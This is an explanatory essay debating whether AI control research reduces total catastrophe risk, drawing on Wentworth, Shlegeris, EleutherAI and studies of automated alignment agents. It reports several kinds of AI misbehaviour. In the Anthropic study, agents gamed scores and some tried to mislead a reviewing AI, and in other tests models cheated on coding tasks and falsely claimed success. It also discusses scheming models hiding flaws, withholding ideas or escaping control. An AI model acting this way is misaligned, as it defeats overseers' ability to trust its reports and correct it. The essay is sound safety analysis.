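The gap in ability matters less where people can check a result without understanding how the system found it. Mathematicians can verify a proof that none of them could have discovered, and chemists can measure how much energy a new fuel releases. But the chemists may still be unable to tell whether the factory the system designed to make the fuel is safe. The developer could refuse to build anything its reviewers don't understand, but it would then give up some of the discoveries it ran such an expensive system to get.

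## Whether controlling the first systems lowers the total risk

A developer might supervise thousands of copies of an expert-level AI, get years of safety research out of them in a few months, and still lose control of a stronger system later. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that most of the danger lies in those stronger systems, and that controlling the first systems therefore does little to reduce the total risk.

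### Wentworth's argument

1. Control research deals only with deliberate subversion by the first transformatively useful AIs.
2. Most of the risk of catastrophe comes from later, much stronger systems.
3. Early AI is most likely to contribute to a catastrophe by producing alignment research that looks right but isn't, without any intent to deceive.
4. Even perfect control would therefore remove only a small part of the total risk.

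On the first point, Wentworth notes that control researchers often say they don't expect their methods to work on superintelligence. On the second, he notes that many researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 2 to 20% because they think early AI has that chance of scheming successfully. He finds the range sensible for early scheming alone. But he expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity by default, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

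He calls the flawed research "slop". For example, a company might ask its early AI how to align a superintelligence and get a plausible plan. Nobody can safely test the plan by building a superintelligence, and the company's researchers have only worked with weaker models. They approve the plan, and the company builds the superintelligence. But the early AI may just have learned to produce arguments that its users like. Asking it to criticise its own plan may not help, because an argument that convinces these researchers is easier to find than a real solution. Someone might even correctly establish that the AI isn't scheming and wrongly take this as a reason to trust the plan.

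Some of his scenarios don't depend on a mistake by the AI. In one, managers never ask for an alignment plan. In another, a large organisation carries out a simplified version of a plan, which doesn't work. One commenter objected that no technical research can prevent such failures, so they don't count against control in particular. Wentworth replied that companies and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly once a field is well understood, as with electrical engineering. That seems right for a company that oversimplifies a good plan, but less so for one whose managers never ask for a plan.

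### Shlegeris's reply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called this a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not convinced that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He said it seemed robustly good to stop early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research. An escaped AI might, for example, push developers to build a superintelligence they couldn't control when they would otherwise have held back. He acknowledged that he had never justified in detail a numerical estimate of the problem's importance.

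He also defined control more broadly than Wentworth did, to include getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming. He wrote that researchers had mostly studied how to stop such AIs from causing sudden catastrophes, which is technically simpler. He thought control would probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admitted that the phrase is vague. But his definition excludes getting good research from AIs that aren't scheming, which he counts as a separate problem, so most of what Wentworth called slop falls outside it.

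About eight months later, Wentworth commented that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### Two effects on the total

Suppose early systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if the world survives them, later systems have a 50% chance. The total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or 55%. Control can lower this total by preventing the early catastrophe and by making early AI safe to use for research that lowers the later risk.

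| | Later risk stays at 50% | Research cuts later risk to 40% | Later risk rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early risk stays at 10%** | 55% | 46% | 64% |
| **Control removes the early risk** | 50% | 40% | 60% |

Removing the early risk alone lowers the total by only five percentage points. If work by safe early AIs also cuts the later risk to 40%, the total falls by another ten points. If the later risk were 90%, as a pessimist might think, removing the early risk would lower the total only from 91% to 90%. The dispute is therefore largely about whether early AI can do research that makes later AI safer.

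Control adds to the benefit of that research only if early AI would otherwise have spoiled it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the early AI is scheming and would ruin all its safety research unless controlled. Control then accounts for an average of two of the ten points, and the other eight would have come anyway. If the chance is 80%, control accounts for eight. So the likelihood of scheming, which Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about but never debated, also determines how much of the research benefit comes from control.

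Control could also raise the later risk, and in the example it does more harm than good if it pushes that risk above 55%. One commenter feared that preventing small disasters would leave people less alarmed about large ones. Another expected developers to use controlled AIs to build superintelligence at least as eagerly as to make it safe. Shlegeris replied that the worry about faster development applies to any measure that gives AI developers more options, but that this didn't make the worry wrong. He still thought it a good bet to develop methods that improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The commenter answered that the worry counts against most alignment plans that don't include a pause.

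Another reply was that scheming AIs would hold back more on safety research, where poor work is harder to notice, so controlling them would help safety most. But a scheming AI might fear a stronger successor as much as people do, and would then have reason to hold back on building one.

Another commenter compared control research, which addresses an early risk of 10%, with alignment research, which addresses a later risk of 99%. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving the stage it was spent on. Spending it on control raises the chance of surviving both stages from 0.9% to 0.95%, while spending it on alignment raises that chance to 1.8%. The gain from alignment is 18 times as large, though the commenter thought both were worth billions given what was at stake. On this assumption, control is the better investment only if the early risk is higher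 than the later one. However, the calculation leaves out any help that controlled AIs give to alignment research.

### More than two stages

Wentworth admits that two stages are a simplification, since there may be a series of systems between the first transformative AI and superintelligence. Each would have to avoid causing a catastrophe, and people would also rely on it to align the next system and to get that system to align its own successor. He thinks the longer chain only adds to what the first generation has to get right.

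Small improvements can also add up across a chain of systems. A later risk of 50% could come from five successive systems that each have a 13% chance of causing a catastrophe. If better research lowered that chance to 10% for each system, the later risk would fall to 41%, close to the ten-point cut in the example. If control instead prevented every failure of the first system and the other four stayed at 13%, the later risk would be 43%. But control can't prevent the honest mistakes that Wentworth expects to cause most failures.

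EleutherAI, an AI research group, has modelled a continuous version of this chain. The model divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work counts as uncooperative if thorough audits would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce successors that also misbehave. In the central case, about 25% of the labour ends up uncooperative, well above the 10% threshold that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily set for high risk. Halving the rate at which cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative successors could bring the share just below 10%, as could making detection and repair three to six times as effective.

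These findings give both sides some support. Accidentally producing uncooperative AI affects the outcome more than how easily AI evades detection, which fits Wentworth's emphasis on honest mistakes. But uncorrected misbehaviour in one generation spreads to the next, so the early and later risks aren't separate, and catching problems early does more good than the two-stage example suggests. The result depends on assuming that all misbehaviour spreads to successors, which EleutherAI says is not true today.

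### What more copies add to alignment research

Suppose each copy produces one research finding a month and a tenth of the findings are wrong. Thirty copies produce about three wrong findings a month, and a human team can check all 30 findings by repeating the experiments. With 30,000 copies, about 3,000 findings a month are wrong, but the same team can still check only 30. If the plan for aligning the next model relies on 20 unchecked findings, the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

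Now suppose an automatic test passes every sound finding and catches 95% of the wrong ones. Only about one in 180 of the findings that pass is wrong, and the chance that all 20 are sound rises to about 90%. A large workforce is therefore far more useful when a problem has a good test.

The calculation is too optimistic if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the developer starts with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each favourable result is twice as likely if the model is safe. Ten independent results would reduce that chance to about 0.1%. If the results all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one,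 which would leave the chance at about 33%, and even a thousand more papers with that assumption would hardly lower it.

Copies of one model are especially likely to have this problem because they share weights and training. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

Thirty copies would do little work, but people could follow nearly all of it. They might also have time to study the copies themselves, unless a successor replaced the copies within weeks.

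Steven Byrnes doubts that even a large, well-behaved AI workforce would make decisive use of the interval. He expects its owner to do scientific research, make money and hold many meetings, but not to make the world safe from somebody else's out-of-control AI. He considers that extremely hard even with millions of AIs that do what their developers intend. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) gives several reasons. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. Byrnes suggests that the only workable defences may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGIs that could get out of control.

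His doubt matters even if early AI does excellent alignment research. Suppose two developers each build a later system with an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the combined risk is 75%. If one of them uses its AI workforce to cut its own risk to 40%, the combined risk falls only to 70%. If the other developer adopts the same methods, it falls to 64%.

But the early AIs might not have to build a worldwide defence. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the AIs' research could also produce evidence that the next step is too dangerous. A commenter on Wentworth's essay thought such evidence could make developers much more cautious, since few people currently believe in the risk. Another commenter expected arms-race pressure to matter more.

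### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic researchers and a colleague at UC Berkeley directly tested whether AI can do useful alignment work (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026). They asked AI agents to train ten known faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's false belief.

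For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. The scoring gave no credit to a method that failed to improve even one of them. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark secret to test whether the improvements carried over.

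For each of the ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated auditor that acts out scenarios designed to provoke it.

The agents' best method also beat the best human idea for fixing each of seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one fault. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers.

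The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and, because the scores were noisy, partly luck. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that many cheap attempts are valuable than that the agents have good judgement. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run by five agents cost less than $1,000 in model use, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

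More agents might not have brought many more ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking, 95% did. If a popular approach has a flaw that the benchmarks miss, nearly all of the agents' methods for that problem will have it too.

In an experiment closer to Wentworth's chain of successors, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore considerably improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least on the audit it is trying to improve. However, the capability gap was small, at two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already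 received some alignment training.

The agents needed supervision even though they showed no sign of scheming. A check of 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported results came from cheating. This supports a smaller point in Shlegeris's reply, that measures designed for scheming AIs can also help with some other failures. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same checks might miss much more cheating by an AI that was.

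### Problems without a score

An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which people already know how to measure. Even for these failures, when agents worked to improve a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others. The agents succeeded partly because people had already built several good tests for each failure.

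Nobody can build a benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed. A scheming model would also try to behave well on any test it recognised, so its score could be excellent from the start. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. An AI researcher can make 30 half-hour attempts in 15 hours, but 30 three-day attempts in sequence would take three months, perhaps the whole critical window. With enough chips, more copies could make attempts in parallel. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

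Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research only has to improve a number, as in the Anthropic study. In what he calls normal science, people judge experiments and test predictions. Conceptual research is the hardest to judge because, as in philosophy, people can only think about whether it is right. He is optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, which he thinks could then help with conceptual research. For instance, AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on how to detect scheming, or on how to help people judge arguments they couldn't assess alone.

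Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more doubtful that success on measurable problems will carry over. Somebody still has to decide what the experiments together imply about a stronger model, and there is no measure of whether that decision is right. Training AI to produce research that people approve of also tends to remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Later results expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a mistake might not be exposed until it causes a catastrophe.

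Current models already produce some slop. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could tell because they knew the tasks were impossible. In alignment research, nobody may know whether a problem has a solution. For now, though, reviewers can catch a lot of bad work. The experts who graded AI-written papers on two unpublished NeurIPS questions easily rejected them, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to spot.

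Wentworth thinks that methods tested on today's models may fail after even fairly small changes. He gives the example of an AI that becomes more capable through vastly more inference scaling. Its reasoning might be as long as the records of a whole society, far too long for people to read. Some of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were harmless, so searching for such passages would no longer reveal much.

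There may be an easier first target than aligning a superintelligence directly. Carlsmith proposes AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, with people still checking its work if necessary. One commenter who disagreed with Wentworth hoped for AIs trustworthy and capable enough to replace all human safety researchers without being superintelligent. Early AI labour would then have to solve only the next problem in the chain. But people would need very good evidence before trusting those AIs with the rest, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are likely to get this kind of judgement wrong.

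Carlsmith discusses three ways to automate alignment research despite the possibility of scheming. Scheming might not arise in the AIs developers want to use, developers might detect and prevent it, or they might get good research even from scheming AIs. He finds the last option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require strong ways to judge the research itself. Control is therefore most promising for problems like those in the Anthropic study, where a test can expose bad work whatever the AI's motives. On conceptual problems, a scheming AI could withhold its best ideas or include a subtle flaw, and its supervisors might never find out.
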